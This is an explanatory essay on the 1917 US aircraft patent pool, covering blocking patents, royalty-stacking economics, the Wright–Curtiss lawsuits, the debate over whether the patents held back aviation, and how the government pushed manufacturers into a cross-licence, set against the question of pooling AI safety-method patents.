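# The 1917 aircraft patent pool, and whether a government could force one for AI safety methods

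## What it means for patents to block, and what a pool does

The 1917 aircraft patent pool was an agreement among American aircraft manufacturers to use one another's patents for a fixed fee on each aeroplane. It settled a long dispute between the owners of the Wright brothers' patent and the company of their rival Glenn Curtiss. Bittlingmayer (1988) recounts in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* that the Wright side gave in after Congress passed legislation to take over the patents. The pool lasted until 1975.

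Whether a government could do the same with AI safety methods, the techniques that keep AI systems behaving as their makers intend, depends on whether patents obstruct safety work and whether sharing them would remove the obstruction. Neither is safe to assume. Even in the 1917 case, it is disputed whether patents were an obstacle. *The Anti Commons Revisited* (Barnett, 2016) argues that patent litigation did not discourage aircraft production.

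### What a patent owner can stop

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. A US patent generally lasts 20 years from the date of application and applies only in the United States. The US patent office (USPTO) warns new owners that a patent does not entitle them to make their own invention, because somebody else may hold an earlier patent on part of it.

Suppose Anna patents the electric kettle. Ben then patents a switch that cuts the current when the water boils. A kettle with Ben's switch is still an electric kettle, so he cannot sell it without Anna's permission. Anna can go on selling plain kettles, but she needs Ben's permission to add the switch. If they fail to agree, nobody can sell a kettle with the switch until one of the patents runs out. Anna and Ben hold blocking patents, which are patents with different owners that are all needed for one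 product, so each owner can stop the others from selling it.

How much Anna can stop depends on her patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent covers. Anyone who does what a claim describes without permission infringes the patent. If her claim reads "a vessel with a heating element inside it", a kettle that sits on a separate hot plate does not infringe. A court decides infringement mainly by comparing the words of the claim with the product. The accused company can also argue that the patent is invalid, meaning the patent office should not have granted it. Until a judge rules, the two sides may honestly disagree about whether the patent blocks anything.

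A patent owner who wins an infringement suit can collect damages and ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the infringement. Injunctions have been harder to get in the United States since the Supreme Court's 2006 ruling in *eBay v. MercExchange*. More often, the owner sells permission, called a licence. The usual price is a royalty, a payment tied to use, such as a sum per kettle.

The threat of an injunction matters most when it comes late. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro 2001) describes a manufacturer that could easily have designed around a patent but learns of it only once the product is in mass production. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose avoiding the patent would have cost $1 million during design and costs $50 million now. The invention is worth at most $1 million to the manufacturer, yet the patent owner can ask for almost $50 million. This is hold-up,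 the use of a needed patent to demand more than the invention is worth from a user who has already committed to it.

Companies commonly clear blocking patents in two ways. In a cross-licence, patent owners permit one another to use their patents. A patent pool is a standing agreement that licenses many owners' patents together, with or without royalties, and often to outsiders as well. The aircraft agreement was a cross-licence in form, run by a corporation called the Manufacturers Aircraft Association (MAA), though Shapiro offers it as an example of a pool. Either kind of agreement may extend to after-acquired patents, those that a member obtains after joining, which protects members against hold-up by one another. Patents outside the agreement can still block members. Those owned by a non-practising entity, which makes no product covered by its patents and earns money from licences or lawsuits,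 are especially difficult to bring in. The entity gains little from a cross-licence because it makes nothing and so doesn't need permission to use other owners' patents.

Governments can also override a patent owner's refusal to license. Under a compulsory licence, the state lets someone use a patent without the owner's consent, normally in return for payment. Under condemnation, the state takes the patent itself for public use and compensates the owner. Government use is narrower. The US government may use any patented invention, or have a contractor use it on its behalf, and the owner can sue for money but cannot get a court order to stop the use. This helps a company build aircraft for the army but not sell them to the public.

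### Why separate owners charge too much

Blocking patents cause trouble even when every owner is willing to license. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot explained the underlying problem in 1838, using the example of brass makers who had to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. Shapiro applies his reasoning to patents.

Suppose several competing manufacturers want to make the automatic kettle, and each must pay a royalty per kettle to both Anna and Ben. For simplicity, assume production costs nothing, so the price of a kettle is the total royalty, p. Demand is Q = 1 − p, so everyone who might want a kettle buys one at a price of 0, and nobody does at a price of 1.

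If Anna charges a and Ben charges b, Anna earns a(1 − a − b). For any given b, her earnings peak at a = (1 − b)/2. Ben's earnings likewise peak at b = (1 − a)/2, and both conditions hold only when each charges 1/3. The total royalty is then 2/3, a third of the possible buyers get a kettle, and the owners earn 1/9 each, or 2/9 together.

If the owners instead form a pool that charges a single royalty p, the pool earns p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Half the possible buyers then get a kettle, and they pay 1/2 instead of 2/3. The owners also earn more, 1/4 between them instead of 2/9.

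Anna and Ben did not charge 1/4 each to begin with because either could then gain at the other's expense. If Anna raises her royalty from 1/4 to 3/8 while Ben keeps his at 1/4, her earnings rise from 8/64 to 9/64. Ben's fall from 8/64 to 6/64 because he sells to fewer people at the same royalty, so he loses twice what she gains. Ben has the same incentive to raise his royalty.

The problem grows with the number of owners. If there are n owners, each owner's best royalty is 1 − p, where p is the total royalty. The n royalties add up to p, so p = n(1 − p), which gives p = n/(n + 1).

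| Separate owners | Total royalty | Share of buyers served | Owners' combined earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (or one pool) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 1/11 | 0.08 |

Shapiro's general result is that n owners produce a markup n times the monopolist's. This holds if buyers are equally sensitive to price at every price level. Along a straight demand line, buyers become more sensitive as the price rises, so two owners here raise the royalty by a third instead of doubling it.

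If pooling is profitable, we would expect patent owners to do it without government help, and sometimes they do. Sewing machine makers spent the early 1850s suing one another over overlapping patents, then formed a pool by private contract in 1856. In *The Rise and Fall of the First American Patent Thicket*, Mossoff uses this history to challenge the view that overlapping patents need a public remedy. The Heritage Foundation's *New Insights on Bargaining for Patented Technology Licenses* reports with approval the economist Daniel Spulber's theoretical argument that bargaining over licences reaches an efficient outcome, and that the separate pricing in Cournot's model need not arise.

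A pool is harder to form with three owners than with two. Suppose three owners each hold a needed patent and would split a pool's earnings equally. If all of them join, each gets 1/12. If one stays out, the pool and the outsider are in the same position as Anna and Ben, and each side earns 1/9. The outsider keeps its full 1/9, which is more than 1/12. The two members split theirs and get 1/18 each, which is less than the 1/16 each would have earned with no pool. So every owner would like the other two to pool while it stays out, and the pool may never form. This is probably the best economic argument for a government to push owners into a pool. The argument is weaker where only two owners matter, although they can still disagree over how to divide the money.

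### When the patents compete

All of this assumes that the manufacturer needs every patent in the pool. Suppose instead that Anna's patent has expired, and Carla has patented a switch that works as well as Ben's. The manufacturer now needs only one of the two switches. If Ben asks 0.40, Carla can ask 0.39 and take all the business. They keep undercutting each other until the price is near zero, and almost everyone who wants a kettle gets one. If Ben and Carla pool their patents, they charge 1/2 and half of those buyers drop out.

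The pool's royalty is 1/2 in both stories, which is a cut from 2/3 when the patents are complements (a product needs them together) and a rise from almost nothing when they are substitutes (one can replace another). Competition authorities make the same distinction. In guidelines adopted in April 2026, the European Commission equates a pool made up wholly or mainly of substitutes with a price-fixing cartel. The licensing guidelines of the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission give a pair of examples much like the kettles, in which two electronics firms pool their circuit patents. The agencies may treat the pool as price fixing if a manufacturer could use either firm's design without infringing the other's patents, but they would be unlikely to object if the patents block one another.

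*Efficient Patent Pools* (Lerner and Tirole, 2003) shows that most patents act as complements at low prices and as substitutes at high ones. Suppose two filters stop dangerous requests to an AI system. One filter alone is worth 10 to a developer, and the two together are worth 14, because each catches some requests that the other misses. If each costs less than 4, developers buy both, and a cut in the price of one brings in customers for the other. If both cost more than 4, a developer buys only the cheaper one, so the owners compete. The paper also proposes letting every pool member license its own patents separately, as a way to sort good pools from bad without deciding whether the patents are complements or substitutes. In the paper's model, this affects only pools that would otherwise do harm. The European Commission does not accept it as a sufficient safeguard where the patents are substitutes,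 since members have little reason to undercut a pool that pays them.

A pool that charges no royalty avoids the pricing problem, and Bittlingmayer notes that some analysts consider such pools harmless even when the patents compete. However, the US guidelines warn that if members must share their present and future technology for almost nothing, they may all do less research because each can use the others' results. A government that wanted more safety research would have to take this risk seriously.

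### Which AI techniques are safety methods

A safety method is a technique used mainly to make an AI system behave as intended or to detect when it does not. In the best-known example, training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the original model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Misuse filters are separate programs that read a system's inputs and outputs and stop harmful ones, such as a request for help making a nerve agent. Interpretability tools turn the numbers inside a model into something a researcher can inspect. Evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities, or whether it behaves differently when tested than in ordinary use.

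Watermarking fits the definition less well. The developer uses a secret rule to bias the model's choice of words, so that a detector can later recognise the text as machine-made. This helps people trace misuse, but it doesn't show whether the model did what its developer intended. Faster chips and better general training techniques fall outside the definition, even though safety researchers use them every day.

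The definition has to refer to a main use because few of these methods serve only safety. Training a model on human feedback teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, but also makes it a better assistant. When OpenAI used this kind of training in 2022 to make its GPT-3 language model follow instructions, evaluators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original with 175 billion. A misuse filter lets a bank offer its customers a chatbot, and a good set of evaluations finds ordinary faults as well as dangerous ones. Watermarking may be the exception, since few customers want their text marked.

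This overlap makes patents on safety methods awkward to share. A patent claim usually covers what someone does, whatever the purpose. A claim on training a model from human comparisons would cover training it to be polite as well as training it to refuse to help with weapons. A government that wanted companies to share methods only for safety would have to limit the purposes each licence allows, rather than just choose which patents to include. Shapiro lists such field-of-use restrictions among the ordinary terms of cross-licences. But the limit seems hard to enforce here, because a single training run can serve safety and other purposes at once. The patent owner would also be giving up part of a commercial lead, and would probably ask for compensation to match.

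## The Wright patent and whether it held back aircraft makers

Orville and Wilbur Wright applied for their patent in March 1903, nine months before their first powered flight, and received it on 22 May 1906 as number 821,393. *Flying-Machine* (Wright and Wright, 1906) claimed a way of keeping an aircraft level from side to side, which earlier builders had failed to find, but not the engine or the propeller. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission points out that no aircraft could fly successfully without some such control. The patent's effect on other aircraft makers therefore depended largely on how many other methods of control it covered.

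### What the Wrights claimed

If a gust pushes the left wing down, the pilot needs more lift on the left. The Wrights' pilot got it by wing warping. He lay face down in a cradle and slid it sideways with his body, pulling ropes that twisted the wings. The left ends then met the air at a steeper angle and gained lift, while the right ends met it at a shallower one.

Warping alone could make the tilt worse. Judge Learned Hand (1910), in *Wright Co. v. Paulhan*, explained that the steeper left wing also meets more air resistance and slows down. The aircraft then swings to the left, and the right wing speeds up on the outside of the turn and rises further. The Wrights turned the vertical rudder towards the high right wing at the same time, which checked the swing and let the left wing come up. A rope tied the rudder to the wing controls, so the pilot could work both with one movement of his body.

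The patent ends with 18 claims. The four that later mattered in court describe what the controls do to the wings without specifying the mechanism. Claim 3 covers a wing whose side edges can move to different angles from each other, with some means to move both at the same time. Claim 7 adds a vertical rudder that turns towards the side with the smaller angle. Claims 14 and 15 cover an aircraft with one wing above another, and add a horizontal rudder for climbing and descending.

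None of the four claims requires the wing to twist. Other claims do, including one for giving the wing "a helicoidal warp" in Google Patents' text of *Flying-machine*. Because the Wrights had claimed the twist separately, they could more easily argue that the broader claims covered more than twisting. They wrote in the description that they preferred to twist the wings, but that their invention extended to "any construction" that changed the angles of the side edges in opposite directions.

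Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle racer and engine builder, instead used movable flaps called ailerons. His biplane had rigid wings, with an aileron at each end, halfway between the upper and lower wings. When the pilot leaned to one side in a movable seat, one aileron tipped up and the other down. If the Wrights had claimed only twisting wings, Curtiss probably would not have infringed their patent. But ailerons also make the two sides of an aircraft meet the air at different angles, and Hand called them an "obvious equivalent" of warping.

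### The suits against Curtiss

The Wrights warned Curtiss as soon as he exhibited an aircraft with movable wing tips, the June Bug, in July 1908. He replied that he was flying it for scientific purposes, and they did not object. In March 1909, however, he and Augustus Herring formed a company to build aircraft for sale. By August, the company was facing an infringement suit, according to ABA Journal's *Wright brothers awarded patent on flying machine*.

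The case went to Judge John Hazel of the federal court in western New York. In *Wright Co. v. Herring-Curtiss Co. et al*, Hazel (1910) described the Wrights as pioneers, read their claims broadly and granted a preliminary injunction, which would last until trial. A month later Hand granted another against Louis Paulhan, a visiting French aviator.

Curtiss posted a bond, money set aside in case he lost, and the court suspended the injunction against him. In June 1910 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed both orders. It did so in both *Wright Co. v. Paulhan* (1910) and the Curtiss case because the sworn statements conflicted, mainly over whether pilots used the rudder together with the ailerons to keep the aircraft balanced.

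The rudder mattered because claims 7, 14 and 15 all include it. Curtiss swore that he used his only for steering, and several pilots supported him. Milling, an army lieutenant who had flown both Wright and Curtiss aircraft, contradicted them. He said that in gusty weather he had tried to raise a low wing with the ailerons alone and got no response, but the aircraft levelled at once when he turned the rudder towards the high side. Judge Hazel accepted this evidence in *Wright Co. v. Herring-Curtiss Co.* (1913) and ruled that even occasional use of the rudder for balance infringed. He also found that the ailerons alone infringed claim 3.

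Curtiss had argued that such a broad reading would make the patent invalid, because other people had thought of movable side surfaces first. An 1868 British patent by an inventor named Boulton shows a flying machine with vanes on its sides and rudders to stop it turning. Hazel thought that the vanes would have unbalanced the machine, and that Boulton's suggestions were too speculative for anyone to build from. Much of the case depended on this judgement, because courts read a pioneer's claims broadly so that rivals could not avoid infringement by changing a detail. If Hazel had seen the Wrights as improvers of a known device, he would have had to read their claims more narrowly, and ailerons might not have infringed the patent.

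Hazel suspended his order while Curtiss appealed. The Second Circuit upheld it in January 1914 in *Wright Co. v. Herring-Curtiss Co.*, an opinion of only a few paragraphs. The judges agreed that the Wrights were pioneers, thought the infringement of claim 3 "too plain for argument", and held that a machine that infringes only part of the time still infringes.

Curtiss still did not stop. Henry Ford, who had fought off a patent on the automobile, put him in touch with his own lawyer, W. Benton Crisp. Bittlingmayer recounts that, on Crisp's advice, Curtiss made a small change to how the pilot controlled the ailerons, and the Wright Company had to begin a new suit. The change probably exploited the wording of claims 3 and 7, which require means for moving the two sides "simultaneously". Ailerons that moved one at a time would arguably fall outside those claims. Claims 14 and 15 lack the word,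 so the company could still sue on them. The new case began in November 1914 and was still going when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917.

### New owners and a second patent

Orville Wright, whose brother had died in 1912, made little use of his victory. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, an online history of the brothers' disputes, his company sued Curtiss again but nobody else, while Orville bought out his fellow shareholders. In October 1915 he sold the company to a group of New York investors. They paid somewhere between $250,000 and $500,000 for the patent, and in 1916 they merged the company with other manufacturers to form the Wright-Martin Aircraft Corporation.

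US patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so the investors had until May 1923 to earn that money back. On 18 December 1916 Wright-Martin wrote to all the major American manufacturers and asked for 5% of the cost of each new aircraft, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. Bittlingmayer puts the demand at $1,000 per aircraft and says the company sometimes got it. The two figures agree if an aircraft cost $20,000. His sources for the $1,000 are a general's statement to Congress and a court judgment, both from the 1930s, so the terms in the letters are probably more reliable.

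The $10,000 minimum would have hurt small manufacturers most. A company with annual sales of $200,000 would have owed 5% of them, but one with sales of $50,000 would have owed 20%.

By then Curtiss had his own patent, number 1,203,550, issued in the autumn of 1916. It describes a "hydroaeroplane", a flying boat with wing flaps. Bittlingmayer thinks it was the first patent to include such flaps. Every manufacturer had switched from wing warping to flaps by 1915, and Curtiss used the patent to claim royalties on all aircraft.

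If both patents were as broad as their owners said, they were blocking patents. Wright-Martin controlled the principle of moving the two sides in opposite directions, and Curtiss controlled the flaps that everyone used to do it. Neither company could build a modern aircraft without the other's consent, and any other manufacturer would have had to pay both. The Wright patent was more secure, because it had survived a trial and an appeal, while the Curtiss patent was seven weeks old when Wright-Martin sent its letters.

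Barnett cites reports that the Wright company tried in 1916 to settle the dispute by merging with Curtiss's company, but gave up for fear of antitrust law. This suggests that the patent owners could have settled without being forced to, but that the government's own competition rules deterred them.

### The case for a deadlock

When the United States entered the war, its aircraft designs were well behind Europe's, and American pilots fought mostly in French and British planes. The usual account blames the patents. Barnett lists Joel Klein and the legal scholar Michael Heller among those who hold this view. Klein, as acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 1997 that the Wright patent still blocked would-be manufacturers in 1917. Heller wrote that gridlock "almost ended flight in its earliest days". The patent was only 11 years old when the dispute ended, so the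 economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine cannot be right that the Wrights blocked innovation for nearly 20 years.

Bittlingmayer makes the more careful claim that some companies hesitated to take government contracts because they feared infringement suits. Judge Littleton's opinion in *Manufacturers Aircraft Ass'n v. United States* (1933) supports this. He wrote that disputes between patent owners had been obstacles to aircraft production. He also wrote that the government was having to pay prices it regarded as excessive, which is a separate complaint. The case concerned unpaid royalties on 2,216 aircraft, so neither side had much reason to contest his account of how the pool began.

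Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, reject the whole account. They argue that manufacturers faced no patent barrier in a market dominated by government demand, and that officials invented the idea of a hold-up to persuade Congress to let them take the patents. *The Patent Wars*, an online summary of their findings, reports that production, patenting and investment all rose in the years before 1917, and that manufacturers repeatedly told the government they were ready to fill larger orders. These statements contradict the claim that manufacturers were reluctant, but companies seeking orders had good reason to say they were ready.

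### What the industry's growth can show

Barnett, who checked almost all of Katznelson and Howells's primary sources, largely sides with them. He counts at least this many new aircraft manufacturers in each year of the dispute:

| Year | New manufacturers | State of the Wright suit |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 23 | Wright Company sues Curtiss |
| 1910 | 52 | Injunction in January, reversed in June |
| 1911 | 64 | No injunction |
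| 1912 | 43 | No injunction |
| 1913 | 29 | Hazel rules for Wright but suspends the order |
| 1914 | 19 | Wright wins the appeal; Curtiss changes his design |

At least 230 companies entered the business in six years, so the patent is unlikely to have closed it. Entry began to fall in 1912, when no injunction was in force, so the court's rulings did not start the decline. But entry kept falling in the next two years, when the Wright Company won in court, from 43 companies in 1912 to 29 and then 19. The rulings may have frightened companies off, but one would also expect such a fall in a young industry with many hopeful builders and few customers. The count cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it does not show how many of the companies ever sold an aircraft.

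Curtiss's record is stronger evidence. Howells and Katznelson write in *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (2014), a post on the Oxford University Press blog, that the Wrights never enjoined his manufacturing. This is a slight overstatement, since Hazel issued an injunction in 1910 and Barnett dates a permanent one to January 1914, but neither order stopped Curtiss from building aircraft. He reported sales of $6 million in 1915 and had orders worth $11 million by October 1916. From 1909 to 1917 he sold 232 aircraft to the US military, while the Wright side sold 26.

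Curtiss could afford a bond and a very good lawyer. A smaller manufacturer might have given up sooner, but the Wright Company mostly left smaller manufacturers alone. Barnett draws on Charles Hayward's 1912 book surveying the industry, which has more than a hundred pages on competing aircraft designs. Hayward thought the litigation had little effect on the market. He noted that the company did not sue most users of its technology, and that both Wright and Curtiss allowed experimental use for free.

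We can't infer from any of this how many aircraft Americans would have built without the patent. Output can rise despite a burden if demand rises fast enough, and from 1914 the war in Europe brought in large orders. Output figures also don't measure quality, and an industry can sell more aircraft every year while falling behind in design, as American makers did in the usual account.

Patent counts are hard to interpret as a measure of progress in design. *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (Meyer, 2025), a preliminary study of about 14,000 patents from several countries, found that filings rose sharply from 1906 to 1910, then fell sharply and stayed low during the war. An American lawsuit is unlikely to explain such a large fall, because France, Britain and Germany granted a large share of the patents. A rise in American patenting would not prove that inventors felt free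 to develop aircraft. A manufacturer that fears a rival's patent has good reason to collect its own, as Curtiss did, and many early inventors filed for the credit, with no product in mind.

### Whether government contractors had anything to fear

Katznelson and Howells, like Barnett, rely heavily on a 1910 law that let patent owners sue the US government for money. In 1914 a court interpreted the law to mean that patent owners could not sue the government's contractors. If that interpretation was settled, a company building aircraft for the army could ignore Wright-Martin's threats, and the fear of suits that Bittlingmayer describes makes little sense.

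The 1910 law gave manufacturers only limited protection. It did nothing for those selling to private buyers or foreign governments, who seem to have made up most of the market from 1914 to 1916. By Barnett's own figures, the military bought only 15% to 35% of American aircraft in those years, by value of sales, and its share did not jump to 94% until 1917. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that patent owners could sue contractors despite the 1910 law, and Congress had to pass a new law within months to stop them.

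Bittlingmayer notes that government contracts customarily made the manufacturer reimburse the government for any award to a patent owner. If the contracts offered in early 1917 had such a clause, a manufacturer might have hesitated to sign even though nobody could shut down its factory. So manufacturers may have been reluctant even if there was no deadlock. They would have been worried about not knowing how much they would owe, which a higher contract price or a government promise to pay could have addressed.

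### Small orders

The simplest explanation for the American lag is that the government bought very few aircraft. Barnett gives these figures for spending on military aviation from 1908 to 1913:

| Country | Spending |
|---|---|
| Germany | $22 million |
| France | $22 million |
| Russia | $12 million |
| United States | $430,000 |

Germany and France each spent about 50 times as much on aviation as the United States. A European manufacturer could pay engineers to improve a design because an army was likely to buy the result. American manufacturers had few customers like that. They also had few landing fields and trained pilots, and their aircraft crashed often. The US Army did not place its first large order, for 74 aircraft from Curtiss, until 1916.

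The Wrights struggled to interest the US military in the years just after their invention, before they had sued anyone, and found more interest in Europe. This timing counts against the argument that the army bought little because patents had left it nothing good to buy. *The Patent Wars* also reports that European manufacturers typically paid more than 5% for the use of aeronautical patents, so if royalties alone could hold back an industry, Europe's should have suffered too.

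The surge in production after the dispute ended in 1917, which supporters of the usual account also cite, is poor evidence because the United States entered the war that year. Output rose and fell with military spending. American factories built more than 14,000 aircraft in 1918 and only 263 in 1922, although the pool was in force in both years.

### The reply, and who was arguing

Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015) is the best-known reply to Katznelson and Howells and appeared within weeks. In it, the lawyer Matt Levy disputed their claim that all accounts of the hold-up go back to two unsupported government letters. He quickly found a *New York Times* report of 19 December 1916 warning that many manufacturers might have to close because of Wright-Martin's $10,000 minimum. The company's president told the paper, "If they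 cannot pay the $10,000, they cannot make good airplanes." The magazine *Aero World* called the terms practically prohibitive for most American builders. Levy also quotes a 1914 newspaper as saying that aviation had been "dormant" since the ruling for Wright because everyone in the industry was afraid to move.

Levy is right that officials did not invent the demand or the alarm about it, because both were in print before the government wrote its letters in early 1917. This weakens the charge that officials fabricated the whole story, but it gives much less support to the idea of a long deadlock. The demand came less than four months before the United States entered the war, far too late to explain why American designs had fallen behind. The 1914 report is better evidence of fear, but it is only one newspaper's description of a mood and has to be weighed against Curtiss's sales over the next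 two years.

People on both sides of this argument had a stake in present-day patent law. Howells and Katznelson present the Wright story as a warning against the Obama administration's campaign against "patent trolls", a hostile name for non-practising entities. The Innovation Alliance, a lobbying group for companies that own and license patents, reposted their article on its patent news page. Levy had been patent counsel at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies that are often sued over patents, and he was writing as Congress prepared to take up patent reform again. Barnett argues that markets usually resolve patent disputes without help, and the aircraft case suits that thesis. This is a reason to trust the dated documents and sales figures more than anyone's summary of them, though it doesn't make any of these writers wrong.

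The people who wrote the documents also had interests. Wright-Martin's investors wanted a return on their purchase. The War and Navy Departments were about to buy thousands of aircraft, and any royalty would add to the price. Katznelson and Howells call the government a monopsony, a buyer dominant enough to push prices down, and they think it used talk of a hold-up to get the patents cheaply.

Whether Wright-Martin was attempting a hold-up depends on what the invention was worth. A royalty of 5% on a control system that every aircraft needed does not look extortionate. The military was paying 18% for machine-gun patents, and in 1917 Congress treated 5% as fair for a single patent owned by an enemy. The manufacturers also had warning, since the Wrights had been suing over the patent since 1909. But by 1916 they depended on ailerons and had no alternative. For small companies, the $10,000 minimum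 could have made a reasonable royalty ruinous. Nobody can say whether Wright-Martin would have insisted on it, because within three months of the letters Congress had authorised the government to buy or condemn the patents.

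## How the government got the aircraft makers to sign in 1917

Wright-Martin's letters worried the War and Navy Departments, which expected manufacturers to add the royalty to their prices. By the end of December 1916, officials had taken the problem to Charles Walcott. He ran the Smithsonian Institution and led the executive committee of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a body Congress had created in 1915 to direct research on flight. In January, Franklin D. Roosevelt, the acting secretary of the navy, and W. M. Ingraham, the acting secretary of war, formally asked NACA for help.

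NACA was an odd choice because it had no authority over the aviation business, as *The Patent Pool*, a chapter of the online Wright history, notes. But it could bring officials and manufacturers together. *Model Research*, a history of the committee on NASA's website (2024), describes a June 1916 meeting about aircraft engines where Howard Coffin, a car executive, complained that some officials thought they needed permission from Congress to sit on committees with manufacturers. Walcott replied that Congress had set up NACA partly to get round this problem.

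Wright-Martin had some reason to doubt Walcott's neutrality. In 1914 Curtiss had rebuilt an old flying machine for the Smithsonian, hoping to weaken the Wright patent by showing that people could have flown before the Wrights' invention.

### From a request to a law

NACA's executive committee discussed the patents on 11 January, two days before the date of Roosevelt's letter. Michael Pupin, a Columbia University professor, suggested asking Congress to change patent law to allow compulsory licences. By 1 February the committee had settled on the less drastic plan of recommending that the government buy the basic patents. Members then met Wright-Martin's representatives, and someone at the meeting also suggested a cross-licence. The company was willing to sell its patent before Congress had passed anything, and only the price remained to be settled.

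On 5 February Walcott wrote to President Woodrow Wilson, blaming the trouble mainly on the Wright patent and asking for $1 million to acquire whatever patents the government needed. Wilson approved. The chairman of the House naval committee attached the request to the navy's annual spending bill as a rider, a provision added to a bill on a different matter. On 20 February, before the bill became law, NACA wrote to the major manufacturers to ask which patents they owned.

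The bill became law on 4 March. The rider in US Congress' *An Act Making appropriations for the naval service* (1917) gave the secretaries of war and the navy $1 million to secure basic aircraft patents "by purchase, condemnation, donation, or otherwise". The two secretaries could decide which patents were necessary.

The 1910 law dealt only with the government's own use of inventions, but the rider covered aircraft for "governmental and civil purposes". If the government had condemned the Wright patent on those terms, Wright-Martin could no longer have licensed it to private buyers either.

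Another clause required the owner of a patent whose validity was in dispute in court to post a bond, and to repay the government if the courts finally held the patent invalid. Wright-Martin's second suit against Curtiss was still going, so the company might not have been free to spend the money until the suit ended.

For comparison, the same act gave the navy about $5.1 million for its aircraft, air stations and aviation experiments, and gave NACA $107,000. Whether $1 million was a good price for the Wright patent depends on what the investors had paid. The online history estimates that they paid at most $500,000, so they could at least double their money. NASA's history says they paid more than $1 million, but that figure may include other parts of the Wright Company.

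### The negotiations

On 22 March NACA's executive committee met the principal manufacturers. Walcott told them the army had ordered 366 aircraft in 1916 and received only 64, and that the services would need about 4,000 a year by 1919. He called legal action against the patent a last resort and said he preferred a cross-licence like the one car makers already had. Each aircraft manufacturer would pay $200 per aircraft, most of it to Wright-Martin. *The Patent Pool* puts this fee at 1.25% of an aircraft's price, a quarter of what Wright-Martin had asked for its patent alone.

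Two days later Walcott admitted to the secretary of war that NACA could not calculate how much the two patent owners, Wright-Martin and Curtiss, would earn. He suggested that the government might prefer to buy the rights from them for $1 million each. The total was twice what Congress had provided.

The uncertainty became a serious problem in April, when the United States entered the war. According to the Manufacturers Aircraft Association's *1919 Aircraft Year Book* (1919), military planners first asked for 3,000 aircraft, and the manufacturers said their factories could supply them. Then British and French missions arrived, and the number rose to 20,000. Under the March proposal, Wright-Martin would have received $135 per aircraft, or about $400,000 on 3,000 aircraft and $2.7 million on 20,000. With so much more money at stake, the manufacturers could no longer agree on terms, and their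 talks broke down.

The larger programme also needed car factories. Car makers had been through a long fight over George Selden's patent on the automobile, and the year book says this made them wary of aircraft contracts while patent suits were pending. The association wrote this account of its own origins, so it had an interest in presenting the pool as necessary. But the arrival of car makers explains why a truce between Wright-Martin and Curtiss would not have been enough for the government, which wanted newcomers to be able to use the patents too.

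NACA restarted the talks by adding two lawyers to its patent subcommittee. One was Curtiss's lawyer, Crisp, who had also worked out the car makers' cross-licence. The other represented Wright-Martin, to balance Crisp. Crisp also had a useful connection to the government, because he had represented Coffin, now chairman of its Aircraft Production Board, in a patent case.

On 14 June NACA's executive committee resolved to limit the total royalties, which under the final agreement could reach $2 million each for Wright-Martin and Curtiss. Crisp and five others then spent two weeks drafting a cross-licence very similar to the car makers'. *The Patent Pool* reports that Wright-Martin and Curtiss accepted the pool in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. Other manufacturers followed in July. The subcommittee submitted the agreement to NACA on 12 July, and on 24 July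 eight companies formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association to run it. The government had never spent the $1 million, and the secretary of the navy thanked NACA for saving it.

### What Wright-Martin stood to gain by refusing

If Wright-Martin had refused to join and sued for its 5% royalty, or about $1,000 per aircraft, its claim on an order for 20,000 aircraft would have been $20 million. It was unlikely to get anything close to that, because the 1910 law only let it sue the government for money in the Court of Claims, and the court would have decided what royalty was reasonable.

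The money would also have come late. The first suit against Curtiss had taken more than four years, and when the association later sued the government over unpaid royalties, it did not win until 1933.

Condemnation might have been quicker, but Wright-Martin could not have set the price that way either. The rider does not specify how officials were to value a patent. The Constitution requires just compensation, and a court can decide the amount if the owner objects, so $1 million was not strictly a ceiling. But it was all the money Congress had provided for all the basic aircraft patents, and Curtiss would have wanted a share.

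If Wright-Martin joined the pool, it could collect $135 per aircraft up to a total of $2 million, which would take about 14,800 aircraft. It could also expect war work. *Clearing Away All Obstacles*, a newspaper report of 12 October 1917, put the government's aircraft programme at $640 million. A 10% profit on $20 million of that work would equal the most Wright-Martin could collect in royalties from the pool. Officials argued, in a passage quoted in Howells and Katznelson's Oxford University Press post, that Wright-Martin's shareholders should earn their return by building aircraft, and that "any return from patents must necessarily fade into insignificance".

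Wright-Martin might have earned more in royalties by suing. A court award of even 1% on 20,000 aircraft would have been $4 million, twice the pool's limit. But the company would have been suing its main customer while asking it for work. The prospect of contracts therefore probably mattered at least as much as the threat to take the patent.

The dates also support this. Bittlingmayer writes that Wright-Martin resisted because it thought it was entitled to large royalties, and gave in when Congress passed the condemnation law. But the rider became law in early March, and the company did not accept the pool until June. In those roughly three months, the likely orders grew several times over, so the company stood to lose more by staying out.

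Curtiss needed much less persuasion. His orders had more than doubled in the last months of 1916, so if he lost in court again, he could owe damages on a very large number of aircraft. The pool released its members from all claims against one another for past infringement. It also paid him for a patent that was less than a year old. According to NASA's history, the March proposal in effect valued his patent the same as the Wrights' much more secure one.

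Small manufacturers also had good reasons to join. The pool charged $200 per aircraft, so a company would have to build 50 aircraft a year before it owed as much as Wright-Martin's $10,000 minimum, and the pool's fee covered the Curtiss patent as well.

### Why the threat was credible

Wright-Martin had to take the possibility of condemnation seriously because the government would have gained from it. By Barnett's figures, the military bought 94% of American aircraft by value in 1917, so the government would have ended up paying almost all the royalties that Wright-Martin collected from manufacturers. If the government had bought only a tenth of the aircraft, condemning the patent would have meant spending public money mainly for the benefit of other buyers.

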